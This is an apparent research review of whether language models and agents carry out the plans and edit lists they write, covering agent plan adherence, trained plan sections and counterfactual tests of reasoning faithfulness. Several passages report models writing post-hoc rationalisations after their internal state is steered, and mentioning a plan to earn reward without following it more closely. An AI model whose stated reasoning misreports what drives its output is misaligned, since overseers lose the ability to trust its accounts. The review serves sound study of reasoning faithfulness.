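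The short comments led to better translations than the long ones for all seven models in all six translation directions. On an automatic quality scale, revisions averaged 83.30 with short comments and 80.67 with long ones. The original translations averaged 83.46 across the full set of sentences, so the long comments made the translations worse, while the short ones left them about as good as before. In a separate test, asking the models for a second version without comments raised the score by 0.39.

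Long comments may give the model more things to change, including things that were fine. In one example, the short version names two mistranslated phrases and asks the model to correct them. The long version also says that the translation captures the main idea, conveys the opening correctly and is understandable. A model could take any of these remarks as a reason to rephrase. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they measured only the quality of the translations, not whether the models corrected the named phrases. Long comments could therefore have led to revisions that followed the comments more faithfully but scored worse, or to revisions that failed to address them.

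Still, the finding raises a doubt about prompts that ask a model to "propose and discuss" its edits, because the discussion becomes part of the input to the rewrite, just as the long comments did. A bare list of edits might work better, at least for small models like those in this study (7 to 27 billion parameters).

### When the model names the fault itself

Some systems for repairing summaries fall between making a supplied correction and making an edit the model proposed itself. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) gave models a news article and a summary that contradicted it. In one condition, the model first had to copy out the faulty words (the span) and then write a corrected summary. The span identifies where the edit will happen but not the replacement text. Another model call then judged the new summary, and the process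 repeated up to five times.

Naming the faulty span helped Mixtral 8x7B correct one-sentence summaries. A measure of factual consistency was 2.707 with this step and 2.549 without it. Surprisingly, giving the model spans that people had marked raised the score only slightly further, to 2.754, and on two other measures the model did better with its own spans. Yet its spans had little in common with the human ones, with an average overlap of 0.314, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers concluded that looking for the fault matters more than finding the right one.

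That may be correct, but the human spans weren't always helpful. In one of the paper's examples, the annotators marked the whole sentence, which gives the model no information about where the fault is. A model that picked a phrase inside such a sentence would get a low overlap score, even if its choice was more useful. The differences between conditions are also small.

The study's "editing success rate", which reaches 98.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, is the share of faulty summaries that the model changed in any way, correctly or not. The study doesn't measure whether the model changed the words it had named. Its examples are more informative. One summary reported that the football club Leyton Orient had gone down a division after losing to Dagenham & Redbridge. In the first round, the model wrote that Dagenham & Redbridge had won the match, and it rewrote the summary to report the win. In the second,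 it wrote that they had lost, and it rewrote the summary to report the loss. Both rewrites matched the model's diagnoses, but the diagnoses contradicted each other.

In another example, a summary stated that Russia's lower house of parliament had approved a bill on passports. The annotators marked "parliament" as the error, but the model blamed the second half of the sentence. It rewrote that half, dropped the first and added a puzzling reference to a "brown threat". Over the next two rounds it tried to repair what it had added and drifted further from the original, until the judging step wrongly passed the result. An evaluator who checked only whether the model edited the words it had blamed would have given it credit, even though it had misidentified the error.

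### From checkable corrections to a model's own vague edits

A word count can show whether a model has carried out an instruction to "delete 12 words" or an item in its own list such as "cut this to 100 words." Results like those in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* are therefore reasonable evidence about exact edits that models propose themselves. If a model often leaves the length unchanged when a program gives it the exact number of words to remove, there is little reason to expect it to do better when it sets the number itself and nobody checks the count.

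For a vague edit like "improve the flow", it is hard to say even whether the success rate would be higher or lower. The edit may be easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify how much the text should change, so the model can stop at any point. When users do specify an amount, even as loosely as "slightly", models often miss it, as the miscalibration scores show.

The judging also gets worse as the request gets vaguer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their judge model with human annotators. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 on planted errors, where the judge had a description of the right fix, and 0.24 on feedback from real users. It may have fallen because real users often complain without saying what they want. That is more likely than an effect of lopsided labels, since the judge's success rates were more lopsided for the planted errors. The human sample for real feedback had only 63 usable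 cases, but the drop is large enough to matter. The 89% and 53% in the table for real users are therefore much less certain than the figures for planted errors, and a rate for "improve the flow" from the same kind of judge would be no more certain.

Asking a judge which version is better overall is a poor way to check whether a model has carried out a subtle edit to tone, because the judge can miss even a definite error. When Gemini had fixed a planted error only with the help of feedback, the judge compared that revision with the one that still contained the error. It preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

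Evaluators can also replace a vague edit with a measurable one. For "make it less formal", they could check whether a formality score fell. Chang and colleagues used a formula based on parts of speech, which counts nouns as formal and adverbs and interjections as informal. Its ranking of two texts by formality matched a judge model's 73.3% of the time. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to do well on the scores, the model lowered a news story's formality score by adding phrases such as "totally getting roasted", which an editor who had asked for a lighter tone would be unlikely to accept.

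Tests that supply the corrections also can't show which edits a model would propose on its own. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a model has to attempt every correction, including those it is bad at. When it writes its own list, it may avoid hard edits, or propose them without indicating that they are hard. A direct test would give a model the same edits twice, once as its own list and once as the user's instructions, and count how many appear in each rewrite. Chang and colleagues' experiment has two conditions close to these, but compares them only on how near the text came to the user's goal.

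## Do agents and reasoning models follow the plans they declare?

An agent that writes a plan and then acts on it is much like a model that lists its edits and then rewrites a text. The main difference is that the agent's environment can disrupt the plan. For example, the agent may plan to take a mug from the countertop and find no mug there. A reasoning model that outlines a solution to a maths problem before working it out is closer to the rewriting model, because the only new text it sees as it works is its own.

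### One agent under three conditions

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four sets of tasks: ALFWorld (134 simulated household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 website tasks), WebArena (204 website tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real bugs from software projects). They ran most of the experiments three times with different random seeds.

In the first condition, the agent had no plan and chose each action based on what it had just observed. In the advisory-plan condition, the same agent received a plan as text. In the enforced-plan condition, a program assigned the work as the plan required.

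The model could declare four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each step. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals, and each subgoal into smaller steps. A search plan consists of several competing plans. The agent tries them one at a time, each from a fresh start, and then a judge model picks the best attempt.

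The program controlled the order in which the model received the steps, but the model could depart from any of them, so "enforced" is a little strong. The prompts for ALFWorld and SWE-bench describe a step from a predefined or hierarchical plan as "a HINT, not a rigid script", and instruct the model to ignore the step if the task needs something else.

### Matching steps to actions

For advisory plans, the rule-based checker mentioned earlier decided whether the agent had kept to the plan. It first removed any text that didn't describe an action. Call the remaining steps $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the agent's actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The agent preserved the plan if there are positions

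$$t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m \quad \text{where } a_{t_k} \text{ matches } p_k \text{ for every } k$$

One agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It found the mug at the second countertop it visited, then did the rest as planned. It still counts as following the plan, because six of its seven actions match the six planned steps in order. It would have failed this test if it had gone to the coffee machine before cleaning the mug and not returned to the machine afterwards.

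This score is all-or-nothing and agreed only modestly with human annotators. The checker also checks only what the agent tried to do, so it would accept an attempt to open a drawer even if the drawer stayed shut.

The researchers didn't run the checker on enforced plans, since the program's own records show that it handed out the steps in order. But an agent can follow the steps in order and still run out of time before finishing them. With enforced hierarchical plans on ALFWorld, agents completed 79% to 85% of the steps, and completed the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks. The checker would presumably have failed the other tasks, so its low scores for advisory plans can't be compared with a score of 100% for enforced ones.

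### How often agents kept to an advisory plan

The table gives the percentage of runs that preserved the plan, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | Overall | Average steps | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 6.2 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 6.1 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
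| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 7.6 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 4.8 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 5.7 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 4.6 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
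| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 5.1 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 6.7 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 5.6 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

(Some of the groups at either end contain very few plans.)

The paper's abstract reports that agents preserved 22% to 45% of their plans on three of the benchmarks, but the range should start at 12% because Gemma's rate on SWE-bench was 12.1%. For WebArena, the paper's text gives rates of 65.6% to 69.1% and average plan lengths of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while its table gives 42.2% to 67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The table is the better source because it breaks the results down by model and length.

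The disagreement matters because the text attributes WebArena's high rates to its short plans. According to the table, WebArena's plans were about as long as the others, and agents preserved more of them even at the same length. The web tasks may have been easier to plan. The checker also used different matching rules for each benchmark, and WebArena's may have been more lenient.

The low rates elsewhere partly reflect behaviour that the plan allowed. Under Oota and colleagues' definition, an agent with a sequential plan may change later steps when it sees the results of earlier ones. DeepSeek chose a sequential plan for most ALFWorld tasks. If it looked around, saw that one step was unnecessary and skipped it, the checker would fail the run even though the agent had done what it declared. The checker is even less suited to search plans. One agent planned to look for a tomato in the fridge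 or, alternatively, on the countertop, and it would have no reason to search the second place after finding the tomato in the first.

### Why long plans fail more often

Longer plans are bound to do worse on an all-or-nothing score, as longer edit lists do. The question is whether the rate falls faster than the extra steps alone would make it. Suppose an agent carries out each step with the same probability, independently of the others. Taking 4.5 and 6.5 as the typical lengths in the two middle groups, Qwen's 36.5% on ALFWorld for plans of 4–5 steps predicts the following rate for plans of 6–7:

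$$0.365^{6.5/4.5} \approx 0.23$$

The observed rate was 9.5%. DeepSeek's 36.7% predicts 24%, close to the observed 21.4%. This table shows the same calculation for every model and benchmark, with the predicted rate first and the observed rate second.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 24% / 21% | 23% / 10% | 36% / 5% |
| Mind2Web | 26% / 31% | 19% / 18% | 13% / 13% |
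| SWE-bench | 14% / 16% | 11% / 14% | 5% / 4% |
| WebArena | 58% / 64% | 47% / 40% | 55% / 54% |

The prediction is within eight points in ten of the twelve cases. In those cases, agents broke longer plans more often mainly because longer plans have more steps to get wrong, with little sign that each step became less reliable. Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld are the clear exceptions. Even if every plan in the shorter group had four steps and every plan in the longer group had seven, the predictions would be 17% and 29%, well above the observed rates.

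The kind of plan may explain these two exceptions. On ALFWorld, Gemma preserved 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, but only 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 10. Qwen's rates were 30.5% and 4.6%, with a similar difference in length. The longer group therefore probably had a larger share of hierarchical plans than the shorter one. DeepSeek, which fits the prediction, wrote only a few hierarchical plans on this benchmark.

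Longer plans may also come with harder tasks. In ALFWorld, expert demonstrations took 3.8 steps on average to examine an object under a lamp and 8.7 to find two objects and put them away. An agent that goes wrong on the second kind of task might have gone wrong even with a shorter plan. To separate the effects of plan length and task difficulty, researchers would need to compare plans of different lengths for the same task.

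### Does keeping to the plan help?

Giving an agent its own plan as advice made little difference to its success rate, which rose in six of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, fell in the other six, and never changed by more than 4.4 percentage points. Enforcing the plan often made a larger difference. The table shows success rates on two of the benchmarks. The last column gives the kind of plan that worked best for each model.

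| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Advisory plan | Enforced predefined plan | Best enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
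| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

DeepSeek's rise from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld is the most striking result, but a search plan gets several attempts at each task, here 3.3 on average. To see how much the extra attempts mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times per task and had the same kind of judge pick one attempt. DeepSeek succeeded 52.6% of the time and Qwen 66.4%. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked raises the rates to 60.0% and 75.8%, still below those for search.

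Extra attempts therefore account for about a fifth of DeepSeek's gain over having no plan, and about half of Qwen's. On SWE-bench, they account for all of the gain from search. DeepSeek fixed 41.0% of the bugs with three attempts and no plan, and 40.0% with search. Qwen fixed 30.4% and 29.6%, respectively.

DeepSeek succeeded on 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks with hierarchical plans, which don't involve competing attempts but do require many more model calls than advisory plans. On SWE-bench, it completed only about 2 of the 14 steps in its average hierarchical plan, yet fixed more bugs with these plans than with any other kind. This may be because the agent often fixed the bug early and didn't need the remaining steps.

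The column for predefined plans, where the agent gets one attempt and can't replan, comes closest to testing obedience. Compared with an advisory plan, a predefined plan helped Gemma a great deal on ALFWorld, helped DeepSeek somewhat and hardly affected Qwen. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 47.2% to 37.2%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the order of the steps, because the agent also receives its instructions one at a time, which may help a weaker model keep track of what it is doing.

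Liu and colleagues set a plan for coding agents and compared how closely successful and failed runs followed it. Two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, followed the standard plan significantly more closely when they fixed the bug. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in failed runs, though this could be chance. It often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and kept to the plan on hard ones, so following the plan was partly a sign that the model was having difficulty.

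A good-looking plan didn't predict success either. Oota and colleagues had a judge model score ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Across individual tasks, the correlation between quality and success was never stronger than 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. This may be due as much to the judge as to the plans. Most averages were above 2.4 out of 3, so the scores may have varied too little to show a strong correlation. The strongest correlation was for Qwen's search plans, which had by far the lowest average score.

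The models weren't good at matching the kind of plan to the task. When the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same. The model's real choices didn't do reliably better than the shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations they tested.

### Reasoning models that write a plan first

Models that solve maths problems follow their plans far more often, at least when developers train them to write plans. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to divide their reasoning into labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, writes a numbered plan and then works through the solution. It ends with an answer and a confidence score.

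In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B wrote solutions in this format to 10,000 maths problems. The researchers kept the roughly 8,000 solutions with correct answers and used them to train three models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the second stage, the models practised on 2,000 mostly harder problems and received rewards for a correct answer, the right sections in the right order, references to the earlier sections, and a confidence score that matched the result. They received no reward for following the plan.

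A judge model, QwQ-32B, then compared the working with the plan. It was instructed to pass only solutions that followed the steps "exactly and in order", without skipping, reordering or adding any. It passed 90% to 97% of solutions, depending on the test and on which model wrote them. The table shows the results for the largest model, along with the verdicts of Claude Opus and of people recruited online.

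| Who judged | AIME-2024 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| QwQ-32B, model before the second stage | 89% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| Claude Opus | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| People | 83% | 83% | 92% | 92% |

The second stage of training had no clear effect on whether the models followed their plans, but it made them mention the plans more often. A solution earned credit just for containing the word "plan" in its working, and the share that referred to the plan by name rose from between 31% and 56% to between 82% and almost 100%. More frequent references to a plan therefore don't necessarily mean that a model is following it more closely.

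The human raters were stricter than either judge model, mainly on the two hardest tests, but they rated only 20 problems per test, with three ratings each. They may have lost track of the steps in the very long solutions to hard problems, or the model may really have strayed more on those problems. The judge models were probably lenient, because the largest model stopped to check or reconsider in about one in ten paragraphs of its working, with an opening such as "Wait" or "Let me double-check". Many of these solutions should have failed under a literal reading of the rule against extra steps.

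These rates are much higher than those for agents for several reasons. A model solving a maths problem doesn't meet unexpected obstacles, as an agent does when it finds a cupboard empty. The plans are also outlines without calculations, so many different solutions would fit the same plan. And a judge model that checks only the general sense is more lenient than a program that needs a matching action for every step. A model following its own edit list doesn't meet unexpected obstacles either, since nothing else changes the text while the model rewrites it. Whether many different rewrites would fit the list depends on how vague the edits are.

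On three sets of hard competition problems from 2024 and 2025, these models did worse at all three sizes than models that Sun and colleagues had trained on the same amount of data without the labelled sections. On AIME-2025, the largest model solved 56.7% of the problems, while its counterpart solved 68.3%. The plan may not have caused the drop, because the models were also trained to write the other sections and to give a well-calibrated confidence score.

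### When an agent should depart from its plan

An agent usually knows less when it writes a plan than when it acts on it. In ALFWorld, for example, it doesn't know where anything is until it starts looking. All three models Oota and colleagues tested did better there with sequential plans, which they could revise, than with predefined ones. DeepSeek succeeded on 63.3% of tasks with a sequential plan and 55.6% with a predefined one. On SWE-bench, revising helped DeepSeek slightly but seemed to hurt the other two. Qwen fixed 30.3% of the bugs with predefined plans and 23.9% with sequential ones.

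Following a plan can cause an agent to fail. The standard plan in Liu and colleagues' study required agents to write a test that reproduced the bug before they fixed it. In some runs, the agent wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its code to satisfy that test and never succeeded. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though the researchers note that it may have seen the fix during training. Agents also didn't always follow a badly ordered plan. When the plan put fixing the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small usually reproduced it first anyway.

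But many departures from the plan are lapses. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, apparently because it stopped them from wandering into unrelated parts of the code. If the agents had been leaving the plan for good reasons, the reminders should have lowered it. Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, so they don't reliably fill in what a plan leaves out. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial", and suggest monitoring it as a signal rather than trying to maximise it.

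It is reasonable to excuse an agent for departing from its plan if it learned something after writing the plan that made the step impossible, unnecessary or harmful. An evaluator can usually check this in the log. For example, if the plan was to take the mug from the countertop and the next observation shows a bare countertop, the agent has a good excuse. It has no such excuse if nothing in the log is relevant to the step.

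This excuse is rarely available to a model that lists edits and rewrites a text in the same reply, because it has seen the whole text before it writes the list. It can still notice that one of its edits was a mistake. The prompt that Sun and colleagues used to create their training data requires a model that finds an error in its plan to correct it and explain the correction. The same rule would suit an edit list, because the reader would then know which listed edits not to expect.

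### Scoring an agent that replans

Suppose the agent with the mug finds the countertop bare. It writes a new plan to open the cupboard, take the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It does all of this, but the new plan no longer includes the two steps for washing the mug.

The agent scores 4 out of 4 against the new plan, but that score doesn't reflect its failure to wash the mug. Against the original plan, it scores 3 out of 6, because it went to the countertop, went to the coffee machine and put the mug in, but didn't take the mug from the countertop or wash it. This score counts the second step as a failure even though the agent found no mug on the countertop. Giving credit for that change raises the score to 4 out of 6. The two steps still missing are for washing the mug, which would matter to the person waiting for coffee.

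Oota and colleagues told their judge of plan adherence to use the latest plan. With sequential plans on ALFWorld, all three models completed exactly as many steps as they had planned, scoring 100% in every run. The perfect scores probably reflect the scoring method as much as how well the agents followed their plans, since an agent that can rewrite its remaining steps can usually avoid leaving any undone. Even so, DeepSeek and Qwen completed only 80% of the steps in their sequential plans on Mind2Web.

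It helps to score the decision to replan separately, as *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* does. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), a judge model gives separate scores for whether the agent completed its plan and whether it replanned sensibly. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* checks whether a revised plan is closer to one a person wrote for the same task, and whether the agent then succeeds. Success is a useful check on the new plan, but it can't show whether the old one needed replacing.

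Abandoning a task is sometimes better than making a new plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) treats the choice between repairing a plan, replacing it and abandoning the task as a comparison of their value. If a new plan would be worth less than abandoning the task, the agent should repair the old plan only while repairing it is worth more than stopping. A score that counts every abandoned step as a failure would penalise an agent for stopping at the right time.

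Evaluators should also report how often an agent replans, because one that writes a new plan at every step has little chance to depart from any of them. Frequent replanning doesn't seem to be necessary. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations, usually fewer than ten times per episode. It earned about as much reward as agents that followed simpler rules, which typically replanned anywhere from tens of times to more than a hundred.

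## Does the written plan shape the output, or only come before it?

A rewrite can contain every edit on the model's list without depending on the list. The request alone may have determined the rewrite, in which case the list only described it in advance.

With one new edit about the café, the library notice can illustrate all four combinations of realisation and causal dependence. The table compares what the model writes after the full list with what it writes if the item is first deleted from the list.

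| Item on the list | Rewrite with the item | Rewrite without it | Realised? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "folks" with "visitors" | "visitors" throughout | "people" throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Correct "libary" | "library" | "library" | Yes | No |
| Delete the sentence about the café | The sentence is shorter but still there | The sentence is unchanged | No | Yes |
| Write out "can't" as "cannot" | "can't" | "can't" | No | No |

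A reader who has only the list and one rewrite can't see the third column. That reader would see "visitors" and "library" as two edits that the model announced and made, and the café sentence as a failure, although the list item did lead the model to shorten it.

### Changing one item and running the model again

To fill in the third column, a researcher has to intervene on the list:

1. Have the model write its edit list, and stop it before the rewrite.
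2. Delete, reverse or replace one item, and leave the others alone.
3. Put the altered list back under the "Edits" heading, as if the model had written it, and have the model produce 100 rewrites.
4. Have the model produce 100 rewrites from the original list too.
5. Count how many rewrites in each set contain the original edit.

The effect of item $k$ is the difference between the two rates:

$$E_k = P(\text{edit } k \text{ made} \mid x, r) - P(\text{edit } k \text{ made} \mid x, r')$$

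Here $x$ is the request with the source text, $r$ is the original list and $r'$ is the altered one. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of the same form for sentences in a model's reasoning. It takes the probability that a particular later sentence appears after an earlier one, and subtracts the probability that it appears when the model has written something with a different meaning in the earlier sentence's place.

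Deleting "replace 'folks' with 'visitors'" from the model's list of edits shows whether the model would remove "folks" anyway. Changing the instruction to "keep the word 'folks'" shows whether the list can override what the model would usually do, and changing "visitors" to "readers" shows whether the model takes details such as the replacement word from the list.

A model can produce a different text each time it works from the same list, so one rewrite from each list is weak evidence. Suppose "really" disappears from 90 of 100 rewrites when the list includes the item about that word, and from 82 of 100 when the item is removed. The difference is 8 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is nearly 10, so it could be chance. If "visitors" appears in 92 of 100 rewrites with its item and 15 of 100 without it, chance is not a plausible explanation.

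This measure would miss most of the item's effect on the café sentence. Out of 100 rewrites each with and without the item, the model might delete the sentence in 2 with it and none without it, but shorten it in 80 with it and only 5 without it. The measured effect would be only 2 points, so it's worth counting any change to the passage as well as the announced one.

Deleting an item from an edit list removes its content, but it also shortens the list and shifts everything after it. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares an agent's internal state with and without its plan in the history, and notes that the two histories also differ in length and token positions. To isolate the effect of the content, it calls for controls such as filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases. For an edit list, a simple control is to reword an item without changing its meaning. The rewrites made from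 the reworded list should then differ from those made from the original list no more than two batches from the same list differ from each other.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the items after the altered one fixed or let the model regenerate them. Keeping them fixed isolates the altered item's direct effect. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, instead replaces a reasoning step with one that contradicts it and re-runs the agent from there, so the later steps can change too. If a researcher deleted an item from an edit list and re-ran the model in this way, the model might write the item again further down.

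### Altering a judge's list of errors

The experiment most like this one is in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025). Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B judged summaries and stories by listing the errors in each text and then scoring it. For each error, the judge quoted the faulty words, explained the problem and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The researchers then altered the list, held it fixed and had the model write the score again.

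| Change to the error list | Share of scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Severity ratings raised or lowered by 1 | 12% to 34% |
| Ratings raised or lowered by 2, with the explanations reworded to match | 26% to 93% |
| A critical error added that covers the whole text | 19% to 71% |

(The ranges cover three models and three datasets.)

The error lists had some influence on the scores, but the judges often gave the same score after their stated reasons for it had changed. In general, making the wording harsher or milder affected the score more than changing the severity number. Deleting errors from the list sometimes moved the score the wrong way, lowering it in typically 1% to 3% of cases but in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion.

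A five-point score is a coarse measure for this test, because a text that already has the lowest score can't go lower and a small shift in the judge's assessment may not change the score. The shares also count any change in the score, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation. A rewrite gives the researcher much more to compare than a score does.

Terentowicz and colleagues mention one metric, TIGERScore, that adds up the penalties in its error list instead of having a model choose the score. Its score therefore depends entirely on the list, as PatchWrite's edits depend on its commands, but it agrees less well with human judgments.

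### Inserting false steps into a draft

Xiong and colleagues studied models that draft their reasoning before answering. They tested separately whether a draft's conclusion depends on its steps and whether the final answer depends on the draft. They used 198 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and 88 on general facts (MMLU).

To test the steps, the researchers inserted a false step into a finished draft and had the model continue from there. The false step might relabel the options, so that A became B. They counted the model as faithful if it accepted the new labels and changed its conclusion from A to B, or if it openly rejected them and stayed with A. To test the final answer, they altered only the draft's conclusion, for instance by adding a sentence in favour of a different option, and checked whether the answer matched the altered conclusion.

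| Model | Faithful to inserted steps, GPQA | Faithful to inserted steps, MMLU | Answer matches altered conclusion, GPQA | Answer matches altered conclusion, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 45.5% | 57.2% | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| R1-8B | 46.1% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-14B | 55.0% | 64.8% | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-32B | 57.8% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
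| OR1-32B | 55.9% | 68.2% | 29.9% | 49.6% |

(The R1 models are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. OR1 is R1-32B after further training with rewards for correct answers.)

The wording of a false step made a large difference. On GPQA, QwQ handled relabelled options faithfully 40% of the time when the step read like ordinary reasoning and 69% of the time when it read like a second thought. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue their earlier line of reasoning.

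QwQ's answers matched the altered conclusion less often than random guesses among four options would. But the altered conclusion was a single sentence at the end of the draft, and the several paragraphs before it still argued for the original answer. A model that followed those paragraphs instead of the last sentence would also score badly, so the result doesn't show that QwQ ignored its draft. The test measures the influence of the last sentence more than the influence of the whole draft.

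The models' answers could also change after the draft. In one condition the models explained their answer before giving it, and in another they had to answer immediately. On GPQA, the two answers agreed in only 49% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. A rewrite is usually longer than such an explanation, so it may give a model even more chances to depart from its plan.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

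*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether a model's final answer can be predicted before it writes out its reasoning. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, at the last token before the written reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers.

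They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. For spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 with every model. For judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, it ranged from 0.808 to 0.961. It was lowest for logic puzzles, at 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning generally helped most on those puzzles, for example raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

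The researchers also pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An edit list could be a similar justification, written to suit a rewrite the model was going to produce anyway. However, the researchers kept pushing at every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the flips don't show that the state before the reasoning determined the answer by itself.

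Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. A probe of the model's internal state predicted the decision with high confidence, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. Altering that state changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalised the change.

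A model's choice may still depend on the text it writes next, even if a probe can already predict that choice. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed for every model. The models usually didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning could still change them. For the same reason, deleting an item from an edit list could easily have a different effect from reversing the item. The model might correct "libary" without being told to, but leave it alone if the list includes an instruction to keep the original spelling.

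A successful probe may also be reading something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which the model names several candidates as it reasons. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The model's internal state contained the next name it would write, but little sign of its eventual choice. This isn't a general rule, because the final answer was easier to read than the next name with a different model, task and type of probe. The finding is also a weaker objection to Cox and colleagues' results, because their probe read the state well before the model wrote its answer.

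### From a single answer to a long rewrite

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a rewrite of even a short notice involves dozens of choices, and there is little evidence that models fix all of them in advance. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text to predict tokens at increasing distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies in any of the three models. *ParaScopes* (2025) tried to decode whole upcoming paragraphs from the internal states of small models, and recovered information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text.

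Better probes might find more, and a rewrite is more predictable than general text because much of it repeats a source already in the prompt. Still, these results don't support the idea that a finished rewrite exists before the list.

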